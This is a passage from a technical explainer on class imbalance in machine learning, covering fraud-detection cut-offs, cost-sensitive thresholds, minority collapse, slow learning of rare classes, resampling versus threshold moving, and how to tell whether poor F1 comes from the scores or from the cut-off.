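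Every row describes the most accurate classifier possible for its data. The AUROC, which does not depend on the base rate, is $\Phi(D/\sqrt2)=0.92$ in all four rows.

Training works correctly here too. The log odds are $Dx-D^2/2-\ln r$, a straight line in $x$, so a logistic regression can represent the true probabilities exactly, and minimising log loss leads to them. The ratio $r$ affects only the constant term. Choi and Seo (2025), in *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets*, prove a version of this for networks with any number of classes. If only the base rates change, the ideal output for each class shifts by the change in its log base rate, plus a term shared by all classes.

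*A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué, 2026) derives the same $\ln r$ shift and compares it with real classifiers. Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué removed positives in stages from a balanced genomic dataset until negatives outnumbered them 100 to 1. Logistic regression and three other parametric models, which assume a fixed form for the boundary or the data, started with a recall of about 0.75 to 0.80, but it was close to zero by 20 to 1. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, still found a few positives at 100 to 1, where logistic regression found none.

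The formula also predicts a steep fall, but a smaller one. A balanced recall of 0.75 to 0.80 corresponds to a $D$ between 1.35 and 1.68, and the best rule for such data would still catch 6% to 17% of positives at 20 to 1. Lack of data probably explains much of the rest of the observed fall, because removing positives to raise the ratio also leaves fewer examples to learn from. At 20 to 1, a training set of 400 cases, a size the paper uses, has fewer than 20 positives. More data could reduce the resulting estimation error, but the loss due to $\ln r$ would remain even with unlimited data.

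The taxonomy is less convincing. It divides imbalance into normal, mild, extreme and catastrophic regimes, and the catastrophic one begins at $r=e^{D^2/2}$, where the rare class supposedly becomes undetectable. But at that value the recall formula gives $\Phi(0)$, or 50%, and Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué's summary table lists average recalls of 24% to 34% in the catastrophic regime. They also multiply $D$ by the square root of the number of examples per feature, which would let the separation grow without limit as data accumulate. They say that the best classifier's overall error rises with imbalance. It falls, as the table above shows, because a rule that never flags anything is wrong only on the positives. They also report that precision rose in most of their models, whereas the ideal rule's precision falls unless the test data stay balanced while the training data do not.

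### What the cautious cut-off costs

In the row with 99 honest transactions per fraud, 100 of every 10,000 transactions the bank screens are fraudulent. At a cut-off of 0.5, the best possible classifier catches about 10 of those 100 frauds and raises about 5 false alarms. It is 99.05% accurate, compared with 99% for a rule that labels every transaction honest. It gives a typical fraud, with a score of 2, a 7% probability of being fraudulent, which is seven times the base rate but still far below the cut-off.

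Whether the bank should mind depends on what the errors cost. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a missed fraud, and suppose that correct answers cost nothing. If a transaction has probability $p$ of being fraudulent, flagging it costs $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ on average, and letting it through costs $p\,C_{FN}$. Flagging is cheaper when $p$ is above

$$t=\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

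This is a special case of a more general rule. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states that a classifier should predict the class with the lowest expected cost, given the probability of each class for the case at hand. The base rate does not appear in the formula, because $p$ already reflects it. A cut-off of 0.5 is correct only if a miss and a false alarm have the same cost.

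Suppose a missed fraud costs the bank as much as nine false alarms. Then $t=1/(1+9)=0.1$, and the boundary moves from 3.30 to 2.20. The table gives total costs as multiples of the cost of one false alarm, calculated from unrounded counts.

| Cut-off | Frauds caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 99.00% | 100 | 900 |
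| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 99.05% | 95 | 817 |
| 0.1 | 42 | 138 | 98.04% | 196 | 659 |
| 0.01 | 84 | 1,571 | 84.13% | 1,587 | 1,713 |

The cautious cut-off is right if both kinds of error cost the bank the same, and lowering it to 0.1 would then double the total cost. But if a missed case costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the cautious cut-off is too high. It saves the bank only 9% compared with having no model, while a lower cut-off could save 27% using the same probabilities.

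A low recall does not by itself show that something is wrong. Even at the better cut-off, the bank misses 58 frauds out of 100, and it should, because catching more would cost more in false alarms than it saved. The last row has the highest recall and is by far the most expensive. It would be the best choice if a miss cost 99 times as much as a false alarm.

In *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, Holzmann and Klar (2024) simulated two normally distributed groups with two features each and $D=2$, and found the cut-off that maximised each of several performance measures. As the base rate fell from 30% to 1%, recall at the best cut-off for the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between predicted and true labels, fell from 77% to 32%. For a variant of F1 that gives recall extra weight, it fell from 87% to 43%. Holzmann and Klar conclude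 that these measures favour classifiers that ignore the rare class, and they propose modified versions that keep recall high.

At a base rate of 1%, the cut-off that is best for their modified F-score catches 76% of positives and flags about 10% of negatives, or about 950 false alarms in 10,000 transactions. For the bank with costs of nine to one, the total cost would be about 1,160, which is worse than having no model. The modified measure suits problems in which a miss is much worse relative to a false alarm, such as some kinds of medical screening. The older F1 variant does well here by coincidence. Its best cut-off at this base rate is 0.099, and the best cut-off for the bank's costs is 0.1 at any base rate. At a base rate of 30%, the best cut-off for F1 is 0.25.

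### When several rare classes merge

Lowering the cut-off, or resampling the training data, which has a similar effect, helps only if the model has learned to score rare cases higher than most other cases. Deep networks don't always learn this.

The lower layers of a network turn each input into a list of numbers, the feature vector $h$. The last layer has one vector $w_k$ for each class $k$, and the score for that class is the dot product $w_k\cdot h$. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. If two classes have the same vector, they get the same probability for every input, and no cut-off can separate them.

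Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, predicted that this would happen to rare classes and called it *minority collapse*. They stripped the network down to its last layer and let the optimiser choose the features directly, within limits on their size:

$$\min_{W,H}\ \frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\text{loss}(W h_{k,i},\,k)\quad\text{with}\quad \frac1K\sum_k\|w_k\|^2\le E_W,\quad \frac1K\sum_k\frac1{n_k}\sum_i\|h_{k,i}\|^2\le E_H$$

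Here $n_k$ is the number of examples in class $k$, $N$ is the total, and $W$ and $H$ collect the class vectors and the features. The two limits stand in for weight decay, a penalty on large parameters commonly added to the loss. If all $K$ classes are the same size, the best solution points the class vectors as far apart as possible, with a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$ between any two. If some classes are much larger, they dominate the average loss, which is then lowest when the common classes' vectors are spread apart and the rare classes' vectors are closer together. In the group's numerical solutions, the rare vectors coincided once the ratio of class sizes passed a finite threshold.

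The collapse happens at the global minimum of the objective, so a better optimiser would only reach it more reliably. With a weaker penalty, the collapse still happens, but only at a higher ratio.

Fang and colleagues proved only that the rare vectors converge as the ratio tends to infinity. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) attributes the exact threshold to later work by Hong and Ling (2024).

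Real networks behaved much as the simplified model predicted. The group trained two standard kinds of image network on ten-class datasets, with some classes cut down to a few examples, and the angles between the rare classes' vectors shrank to zero. Complete collapse sometimes required extreme imbalance. A ResNet trained on seven common and three rare classes of photographs reached it with 5,000 images in each common class and one in each rare class.

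Accuracy suffered well before that. On pictures of clothing at 1,000 to 1, with six images in each rare class, the same kind of network classified 66% of all test images correctly but only 5.5% of those from the rare classes. Six images would give poor results anyway, but adding data about the common classes made them worse, since the networks did better on the rare classes when the common classes also had only six images each. Repeating the rare examples during training helped only partly.

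A bank that only separates fraud from legitimate activity has one rare class, so there are no other rare classes for it to merge with. If the bank also wants to distinguish stolen cards, hijacked accounts and forged applications, the network may treat all three alike. The sum of their probabilities might still be a usable fraud score, but an investigator could not tell from it which kind of fraud to look for.

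Later work has found the same effect in *contrastive learning*, which trains a network to give similar features to examples of the same class and different features to the rest. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves that the rare classes collapse if one common class makes up a large enough share of the data, although the threshold in the proof may be higher than necessary. Some researchers have tried to prevent collapse by fixing the class vectors in advance at equal angles. According to *All-around Neural Collapse for Imbalanced Classification* (2024), this is not enough, because the features of the rare classes also deteriorate.

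### When the average loss hides slow learning

Training for longer does not fix minority collapse. Often, though, the network would eventually learn the rare class, but engineers stop training too soon because the loss curve looks flat.

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, trained a small GPT-2 language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in Wikipedia articles. They sorted the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the text. When they used stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples at each step, the loss fell for common tokens but hardly moved for the rarest. When they used Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, the loss fell in every group.

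The average loss weights each class by its frequency $\pi_k$, so the gradient does too. In a toy problem with a separate parameter for each class, a gradient step of size $\alpha$ multiplies class $k$'s distance from its optimum by $1-\alpha\pi_k$. For a rare class this factor is almost 1, so learning is slow. Larger steps would speed it up but make training unstable for the common classes. Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, which largely cancels $\pi_k$.

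For a simple linear model trained by gradient descent in very small steps, Kunstner and colleagues prove that the loss on class $k$ eventually falls in proportion to $1/(\pi_k t)$, where $\pi_k$ is the class's share of the training data and $t$ is training time. Solving their equations for two classes in a 99 to 1 ratio gives a starting loss of 0.693 for both. By the time the average loss has fallen by 98%, to 0.015, the loss is 0.010 on common cases and still 0.496 on rare ones. Learning the rare class perfectly would lower the average by only another 0.005, which an engineer would barely see on a plot of the average loss.

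Unlike fraud cases, rare words together make up a large part of any text, so slow progress on them keeps the average loss high and people notice. Kunstner and colleagues reproduced this with images by adding about 10,000 artificial classes of five images each to a set of handwritten digits, so that the new classes made up half of the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half. The same thing happened when every step used the full dataset, so small batches were not the cause.

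In the simple linear model, the loss on rare cases falls slowly from the start. Adding a constant term makes this loss rise at first, as the model learns that the class is rare. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) observed this in deep networks on a range of datasets. On most of them, recall on the rare class dropped to 0% early in training and recovered only after the network had learned the common class. One exception was a set of network-intrusion records with 110 common cases for each rare one. The network learned both classes equally well there, so a high ratio of common to rare cases does not always delay learning of the rare class.

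In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) measured how long networks can take to learn a rare class. They removed 99% of the images of one class from a standard ten-class set and trained several networks on the remaining images. In a ResNet-18, training accuracy on the rare class stayed near zero for about 60 passes through the data. The smallest network needed 450% more training to reach 90% accuracy on the rare class than to reach 90% overall, and the largest needed 145% more. Overall accuracy could not reveal this delay, because the rare class made up only about 0.1% of the images.

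Another of their experiments shows why such a network can seem to have converged. With a rare group of about 3%, they first trained a network on the common cases alone until it settled, then continued on all the data. The parameters needed to change by only 0.6% of their overall size to account for the rare cases, but this took 469 passes. At the point that is best for the common cases, the gradient from those cases is zero, so only the rare cases still move the parameters, and they do so very slowly because there are so few of them. This training order was deliberately unfavourable. From an ordinary random start, the network reached 99% accuracy overall after 100 passes and on the rare group after 140.

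Besides training for longer, engineers can change the optimiser. Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, repeated the GPT-2 experiment and tracked the rarest 5% of tokens. With SGD, the loss on these tokens rose throughout the run, while the loss on the other tokens fell steadily. With AdamW, a variant of Adam, and Muon, a newer optimiser that rescales whole matrices of weights, the loss on the rarest tokens rose at first and then fell.

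The paper also derives upper bounds on the time before training can begin to favour a rare group over the majority. If $\psi$ measures the group's weight in the loss, the bound grows as $1/\psi^2$ for gradient descent and as $1/\psi$ for a simplified version of Adam. Reducing the group's weight to a tenth therefore raises the bound 100-fold for gradient descent and 10-fold for the simplified Adam. Lezane and colleagues note that these upper bounds don't prove that one method is faster on any given problem. In preliminary tests with AdamW, Bachoc and colleagues had found a relative delay comparable to that of plain gradient descent. A better optimiser may therefore speed up learning on all cases and still learn the rare ones last.

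Rare cases can be hidden inside a common class instead of having their own label. Lezane and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a patch of forest was lodgepole pine or anything else, two labels of roughly equal size. Aspen made up 1.6% of the data but was labelled "anything else", so an engineer who checked only the base rate of each label would have found no imbalance. Early in training, SGD classified 88% of the majority and 51% of the aspen correctly, while AdamW reached 91% and 64%.

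## Should one move the cut-off or rebalance the training data?

An engineer whose fraud model flags almost nothing can lower the cut-off without changing the model, or rebalance the training so that frauds count for more. Rebalancing is very popular. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) counted 34,416 works that cite the original paper on a single rebalancing method. Yet if a model can learn the true probabilities, both remedies lead to the same decisions.

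### What rebalancing does to a probability

Of the bank's 10,000 transactions, 100 are fraudulent. If the engineer wants the two classes to count equally, there are four common ways to do this.

- *Random undersampling* keeps all 100 frauds and a random 100 of the honest transactions, and discards the rest.
- *Random oversampling* keeps everything and adds randomly chosen copies of the frauds until there are 9,900 of them.
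- *SMOTE*, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, also brings the frauds up to 9,900, but the additions are artificial. It takes a real fraud $x_i$, finds its five nearest neighbours among the other frauds, picks one of them, $x_j$, at random, and places a new fraud at $x_i+\lambda(x_j-x_i)$, where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The new point therefore lies on the straight line between two real frauds.
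- *Class weights* leave the data as they are and multiply the loss on every fraud by 99.

Let $p$ be the true probability that a transaction is fraudulent, and suppose that frauds now count $w$ times as much as before, relative to honest transactions. If the model outputs $q$, its expected log loss on this transaction is $-wp\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best output:

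$$\frac{q}{1-q}=w\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Rebalancing multiplies the odds for every transaction by the same number. For the model with a single warning sign, $w=99$ turns the 16% probability into 95% and the 0.2% into 17%. At a cut-off of one half, the model now flags the 500 transactions with the sign, but the ranking and the AUROC are unchanged. The original model would have flagged the same transactions at a cut-off of 0.01, because rebalancing turns a probability of 1% into 50%.

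Full balancing is therefore an indirect way of moving the cut-off to the base rate. For the bank, this assumes that a missed fraud costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. If it actually costs nine times as much, giving fraud cases a weight of 9 would produce the right decisions at a cut-off of one half.

To get the real probabilities back, one divides the odds by $w$. If $\pi$ is the base rate in the world and $\pi'$ the base rate in the rebalanced data, this becomes

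$$p=\frac{q\,r}{q\,r+(1-q)\,s},\qquad r=\frac{\pi}{\pi'},\quad s=\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi'}$$

With $\pi=0.01$ and $\pi'=0.5$, the 95% turns back into 16%.

In practice the two remedies can give different results. Undersampling discards 9,800 of the 10,000 transactions, which makes every estimate less reliable. SMOTE adds artificial frauds with combinations of feature values that real frauds may never have. If a model is too simple to represent the true probabilities, extra weight on the frauds can also change how it ranks transactions. Only experiments can show whether these differences help.

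### The case against resampling

The best-known experiment is by van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They used data on 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary. The tumour was malignant in 20% of the women. They trained logistic regressions on 2,695 of the women to predict malignancy from age, tumour size and the number of small growths in the tumour, and tested them on the rest.

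With no correction and a cut-off of 0.5, sensitivity (another name for recall) was 31%, and specificity, the share of benign tumours that the model left unflagged, was 96%. The researchers then either lowered the cut-off to 0.192, the base rate in the training data, or kept it at 0.5 and retrained the models on data balanced by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE. Each of these changes raised sensitivity to between 69% and 75% and lowered specificity to between 74% and 78%. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 throughout.

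The probabilities, however, were very different. A model's *calibration intercept* is the amount one has to add to its log odds to make its predictions right on average, so a negative value means it overestimates risk. The intercept was 0.06 for the uncorrected logistic regression and between −1.32 and −1.50 after resampling. The formula above predicts about −1.44, because raising the base rate from 19.2% to 50% multiplies the odds by 4.2, and the logarithm of 4.2 is 1.44. After such a shift, the model would give a woman with a 20% risk of cancer a risk of about 51%.

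The group also ran 24 simulated scenarios, 2,000 times each, with base rates of 30%, 10% and 1%. The median AUROC without resampling was never lower than with it. At a base rate of 1%, the median intercept after resampling was −4.5 or lower. Balancing the classes should by itself shift the intercept by about −4.6, the negative of the natural logarithm of 99. Refitting a single constant removed nearly all of this error. One exception was undersampling with 24 predictors at a base rate of 1%, which left about 25 cases in each class, too few for ordinary logistic regression to estimate the model reliably.

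Van den Goorbergh and colleagues conclude that "outcome imbalance is not a problem in itself". Their results support this for logistic regression, but the simulations could hardly have shown otherwise, because the simulated outcomes came from a logistic formula. The model could therefore represent the true probabilities exactly, and it had no flaw for rebalancing to offset.

Later results with other models are mostly similar. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) collected ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and retrained published risk models on them, including boosted trees, a random forest and a neural network. Compared with training on the original data, oversampling lowered the AUROC by 0.002, undersampling by 0.004 and SMOTE by 0.01. The *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), worsened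 by 0.029 to 0.080.

### The case for resampling

Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, got a different result with a larger set of tasks, training four kinds of model on 45 classification tasks for a total of 2,025 fits. For each fit, Musayev used one held-out part of the data to choose the cut-off with the highest F1 and another for testing. This raised F1 by 0.059 on average over the default cut-off of 0.5. Combining SMOTE with a tuned cut-off raised it by 0.076.

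This looks like an advantage for SMOTE, but the averages hide where it comes from.

| Model | F1 gain from tuning the cut-off | F1 gain from SMOTE plus tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.044 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Random forest | 0.101 | 0.092 |
| Neural network | 0.035 | 0.170 |

Adding SMOTE to a tuned cut-off made the result worse for three of the four models, and SMOTE's advantage comes entirely from the fourth, the neural network. This may be because Musayev stopped training the networks early, when they may not yet have learned the rare class. Balanced data would speed up that learning, which a lower cut-off cannot do.

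The gain from tuning the cut-off was largest, at 0.120, for tasks with 15 to 40 negatives per positive. It was slightly negative below 5 to 1 and fell to 0.045 above 100 to 1. Musayev suggests that the most imbalanced tasks had too few positives to choose a cut-off reliably, which may be right, but the evidence is weak. Thirty of the 45 tasks are synthetic, including every task with more than 40 negatives per positive, and the other 15 come from three sources. By default, the scikit-learn function that generated the synthetic tasks gives 1% of cases a random label, which would explain why tasks designed for a ratio of 1,000 to 1 had at most 178 negatives per positive. If so, most of the positives in those tasks were labelled at random, and no cut-off could detect them.

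An average F1 gain over such different tasks is also hard to interpret. According to *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, random guessing gives an F1 of about 0.5 when half the cases are positive, but below 0.1 when only 5% are. A gain of 0.05 is therefore small in the first setting but large in the second.

In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) also examined predicted probabilities, using random forests and gradient boosting on five public datasets. Liu measured the *expected calibration error*, which is the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of positives across ten bands of predictions. The error was 0.052 without resampling, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE, 0.064 with oversampling and 0.186 with undersampling.

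Apart from undersampling, these effects are much smaller than in logistic regression. This is probably because Liu let the random forest's trees grow until each final branch contained only one class. Such a branch gives the same prediction however many copies of an example it holds, so the new base rate has little effect on the model.

This may also explain why the conversion formula failed here. Applied to boosted trees trained with SMOTE, it raised the calibration error slightly, from 0.090 to 0.096. Liu attributes this to SMOTE changing what the positives look like as well as how many there are. But if the trees never multiplied the odds by the full factor, dividing by it would overcorrect. Trying the formula after plain oversampling, which doesn't change what the positives look like, could help separate the two explanations.

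Undersampling did the most damage on a dataset with 34 positives among 2,417 cases, where the calibration error rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the training set having only about 50 cases, because a random balanced subset of the same size did equally badly. But the balanced subset also has the wrong base rate, which could account for the result on its own. A model that predicted the subset's base rate of 50% for every case would have an error of 0.486, because the true rate is 1.4%.

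*Recalibration* fits a curve that maps a model's scores to observed frequencies. After training with SMOTE, recalibration on data that the model had not seen cut the error from 0.061 to between 0.021 and 0.025. This is lower than the error without resampling, but Liu did not recalibrate the models trained on the original data, so recalibration alone may explain the improvement.

### Why the studies disagree

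The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement. Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling on 106 datasets and six kinds of model, for a total of 636 dataset-model pairs.

| Measure | Pairs in which SMOTE did better |
|---|---|
| G-mean | 83.5% |
| F1 | 61.8% |
| AUROC | 49.7% |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 34.3% |

SMOTE also made the Brier score worse in 470 of the pairs, so a researcher could use the same experiment to recommend SMOTE or to warn against it.

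The *G-mean* is the geometric mean of recall and specificity. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, the G-mean is highest when the boundary lies halfway between the two means, which is where training on balanced data puts it. The measure therefore favours rebalancing almost by definition. It also ignores precision, so many false alarms barely lower it when negatives are numerous. Still, Intharah and colleagues got a G-mean about 0.04 higher by tuning the cut-off of a random forest or gradient boosting without resampling than by using SMOTE.

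That points to a second cause, the choice of comparison. Resampling looks good next to an unadjusted model with a cut-off of 0.5, but so would almost any change that flags more cases. Of the 71 studies that Intharah and colleagues examined, only three included a moved cut-off in the comparison and only one included plain class weights.

Whether rebalancing helps also depends on the type of model. A 2019 benchmark by György Kovács, which the review summarises, found that SMOTE raised the average AUROC, a measure of ranking, from 0.812 to 0.881 for a single decision tree and from 0.857 to 0.900 for a support vector machine. Kovács did not test strong ensembles such as gradient boosting, and a 2022 study by Elor and Averbuch-Elor found that balancing helped weaker models but not strong ones.

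Some reported gains from rebalancing are errors. If someone applies SMOTE before splitting the data, artificial points derived from test cases end up in the training set, and the test results look better than they should. Intharah and colleagues read 110 applications of resampling in full and found this mistake in 46. In research on predicting premature birth, more than 20 studies had reported nearly perfect scores that fell sharply when other researchers split the data before resampling.

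For a model that ranks cases well, the evidence favours keeping the original data and moving the cut-off, which takes little computation and leaves the predicted probabilities usable. Resampling is worth trying with a neural network or a weak model, but it should be judged by whether it improves the ranking on test data that has not been resampled, or beats a tuned cut-off.

### What the cut-off should be tuned for

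If the bank knows what its errors cost and the probabilities are calibrated, the costs determine the cut-off and there is nothing to tune. Doctors often find it easier to begin with the cut-off, by asking at what risk $t$ they would just be willing to treat. A doctor who says 10% accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. *Net benefit* uses this exchange rate to score a model on $N$ patients:

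$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{TP}{N}-\frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{FP}{N}$$

Treating nobody scores zero. The same formula applies to the bank, where $t=0.1$ if a missed fraud is as bad as nine false alarms. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, a cut-off of 0.1 gives a net benefit of 27 caught frauds per 10,000 transactions, and a cut-off of 0.5 gives 9. Training on fully balanced data and using a cut-off of 0.5 gives −90, so the bank would do better with no model.

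A *decision curve* plots net benefit against the threshold $t$. For the ovarian tumours, the resampled models had negative net benefit at thresholds of 0.3 and above because their probabilities were inflated. When such a model predicts a 30% risk, the real risk is about 9%, so doctors would treat many women whose real risk is below the chosen threshold.

Where nobody can name the costs, engineers often choose the cut-off with the highest F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that, for calibrated probabilities, this cut-off equals half the highest F1 that the model can reach. The reason is fairly simple. F1 can be written as

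$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{\text{cases flagged}+\text{positives}}$$

Flagging one more case with probability $p$ adds $2p$ to the numerator of F1 on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if $2p$ is greater than the current F1, so flagging further cases helps until $p$ falls to half of F1. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same result with calculus. Because F1 cannot exceed 1, the best cut-off is never above 0.5.

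The theorem explains two puzzling results in Musayev's study. Tuning the cut-off did not improve the random forest on a well-known set of card transactions, although the random forest gained the most across the 45 tasks. Its F1 on the card data was 0.86, so the ideal cut-off for calibrated probabilities would be 0.43, close to the default of 0.5. The tuned cut-off averaged 0.42. Musayev also expected tuning to help most where probabilities were badly calibrated, but found almost no relationship (a correlation of −0.09 between calibration error and the gain in F1). Even a perfectly calibrated model needs a cut-off far below 0.5 if its best F1 is low, so it too can gain from tuning.

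Maximising F1 also has awkward consequences. Whether a case gets flagged depends on the other cases in the batch, because they affect the best attainable F1. And if a model gives every case the same probability, flagging everything gives the highest expected F1. Lipton and colleagues saw this problem when they assigned 26,853 subject labels to medical articles, using cut-offs that maximised F1 for each label separately. Their model had learned next to nothing about the label "Platypus", but more than a third of the test articles received it.

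Choosing the cut-off from a sample risks picking one that looks good only by luck. Lipton and colleagues show that when a model's scores are useless, a cut-off that flags only the top-scoring case can appear to be the best one. They also show that, at a base rate of $b$, the chance of this doesn't shrink until the sample exceeds about $(1-b)/b^2$ cases, which is 9,900 at a base rate of 1% and nearly a million at 0.1%. For small datasets, *A simple plug-in bagging ensemble based on threshold-moving* avoids tuning and sets the cut-off halfway between the base rate and 0.5. In the bank's example this is 0.255, which gives an F1 of 0.30, slightly below the best possible 0.32.

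A more serious problem is that maximising F1 itself means neglecting very rare events, as maximising its variant did in the simulations by Holzmann and Klar. The table uses the optimal cut-offs they calculated for scores distributed like those in the bank's example. The last column shows how many false alarms would have to cost as much as one missed fraud for the F1 cut-off to be the cheapest as well.

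| Base rate | Best cut-off for F1 | Best F1 | Recall | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.61 | 62% | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.16 | 0.32 | 32% | 5.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.065 | 0.13 | 13% | 14 |
| 0.01% | 0.021 | 0.042 | 4.6% | 47 |

Tuning for F1 catches more frauds than a cut-off of 0.5, but recall still falls towards zero as frauds become rarer. The last column shows that the implied cost of a miss changes with the base rate and the quality of the model, although the real cost does not.

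By contrast, maximising the G-mean or balanced accuracy (the plain average of recall and specificity) flags too many honest customers when fraud is rare. Recall stays at 84% in every row because the boundary never moves. But at a base rate of 0.01%, the bank would investigate almost 1,900 honest customers for each fraud it caught, compared with about 25 at the best cut-off for F1.

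## How does one tell whether the scores or the cut-off are at fault?

Moving the cut-off helps only if the scores rank most frauds above most honest transactions. A bank with some labelled test cases can tell whether its scores or its cut-off are at fault before it spends money on retraining.

### Splitting the gap

The check starts with rules that need no model. Flagging every case gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate $b$, so its F1 is

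$$F_{\text{all}}=\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

Flagging every case gives an F1 of $F_{\text{all}}$, which is 0.02 at a base rate $b$ of 1%, 0.18 at 10% and 0.67 at 50%. Flagging a random share $q$ of the cases gives $2bq/(b+q)$, which is lower than $F_{\text{all}}$ for any $q$ below 1. An F1 below $F_{\text{all}}$ is no evidence that a detector has learned anything, although the detector may still be useful because it may raise far fewer alarms.

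The next step is to measure ranking quality with AUROC, which needs no cut-off, because F1 also depends on the cut-off and the base rate. In *From Patterns to Threats*, Ogunsusi (2023) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on normal traffic between industrial devices. Traffic that it reconstructed badly counted as an attack, with the cut-off chosen on labelled validation data. The F1 was 0.83 and the AUROC 0.88. The bank's model with a single warning sign has the same AUROC, but its F1 is 0.27 at a sensible cut-off. Attacks made up 27% of Ogunsusi's data. If fraud were that common, flagging the warning sign would give an F1 of 0.84, so the base rate could explain the whole difference.

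The third step is to find the best F1 that any single cut-off could reach. The engineer sorts the test cases by score, calculates F1 with the cut-off at each score in turn, and keeps the highest value, $F^*$. This uses the true labels of the test cases, which nobody has when the system is running, so $F^*$ is a diagnostic and not a performance figure. If $F$ is the F1 at the cut-off now in use, the shortfall from a perfect F1 splits into two parts:

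$$1-F=\underbrace{(F^*-F)}_{\text{cut-off}}+\underbrace{(1-F^*)}_{\text{scores}}$$

Moving the cut-off can recover the first part at most.

The scores can account for much of the shortfall even when training went well. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores and 1% fraud, F1 is 0.17 at a cut-off of one half and 0.32 at the best cut-off. The cut-off therefore accounts for 0.15 of the shortfall from a perfect F1 of 1, and the scores account for the other 0.68. Those scores already give the true probability of fraud for every transaction, so only new information about the transactions could improve them.

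A fault in the scores can also look like a badly chosen cut-off. In *Learning Discriminative and Generalizable Anomaly Detector for Dynamic Graph with Limited Supervision*, Tian, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied detectors for streams of interactions, such as payments between accounts. They found that detectors trained without labels tend to give scores in a narrow, low range, where normal and anomalous cases overlap. A small drift in the data then changes many decisions, so a cut-off that worked last month may fail this month. An engineer can check for this problem by choosing the best cut-off on data from one period and applying it to the next.

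### A detector whose loss fell by nine-tenths

*NV-Tesseract-AD*, a paper from NVIDIA, reports a case in which the optimiser succeeded but the detector still missed most anomalies. Gautam, Ravikiran and colleagues (2026) trained a network on recordings from many kinds of sensors and computer systems. They hid part of each recording, added noise to the hidden part, and trained the network to predict the noise, making the task harder in later stages. In use, the network reconstructs the recording, and the anomaly score at each moment is the average absolute difference between the real and reconstructed values.

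The training loss fell from 0.85 to 0.126 after 30 passes through the data, 0.088 after 60 and 0.086 after 90, then rose slightly. This loss did not use labels. About 3% of the training points were anomalous, and the researchers deliberately left them in, so reconstructing anomalies well also lowered the loss. A network that reconstructed everything perfectly would have the lowest possible loss, but its anomaly scores would be useless.

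The group turned scores into decisions with two automatic methods, SCS and MACS, which set cut-offs from the scores alone. They then searched 640 settings of SCS, using the labels to pick the best, and calculated the best F1 achievable with a fixed cut-off.

| Cut-off | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default SCS | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Default MACS | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Best of 640 SCS settings | – | – | 0.218 |
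| Best fixed cut-off, using the labels | 0.178 | 0.387 | 0.244 |

Gautam and colleagues conclude that the main remaining bottleneck is the cut-off, not the network, because the tuned setting differs from the best fixed cut-off by only 0.026, while the default differs by 0.084. But all of these figures come from the same scores. The small difference shows that the search was thorough, and a thorough search would come close to the best cut-off even if the scores were random.

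Splitting the shortfall in F1 between the cut-off and the scores instead attributes most of it to the scores. With default SCS, F1 falls 0.84 short of perfect. The cut-off accounts for 0.084 (10%) and the scores for 0.756. With MACS, the cut-off accounts for 14%. Results look similar on three other datasets, where the best fixed cut-off gave an F1 between 0.10 and 0.22, depending on the dataset and on how the network generated its reconstructions.

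The group's view has some merit. Raising F1 from 0.16 to 0.244 improves it by about half and requires no retraining. SCS also adapts its cut-off to different stretches of a recording, so its F1 is not strictly limited to what the best fixed cut-off achieves, and a better adaptive method might exceed 0.244. Such a method could then recover part of the loss that the formula attributes to the scores, though nobody has shown how much.

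### One test set, two base rates

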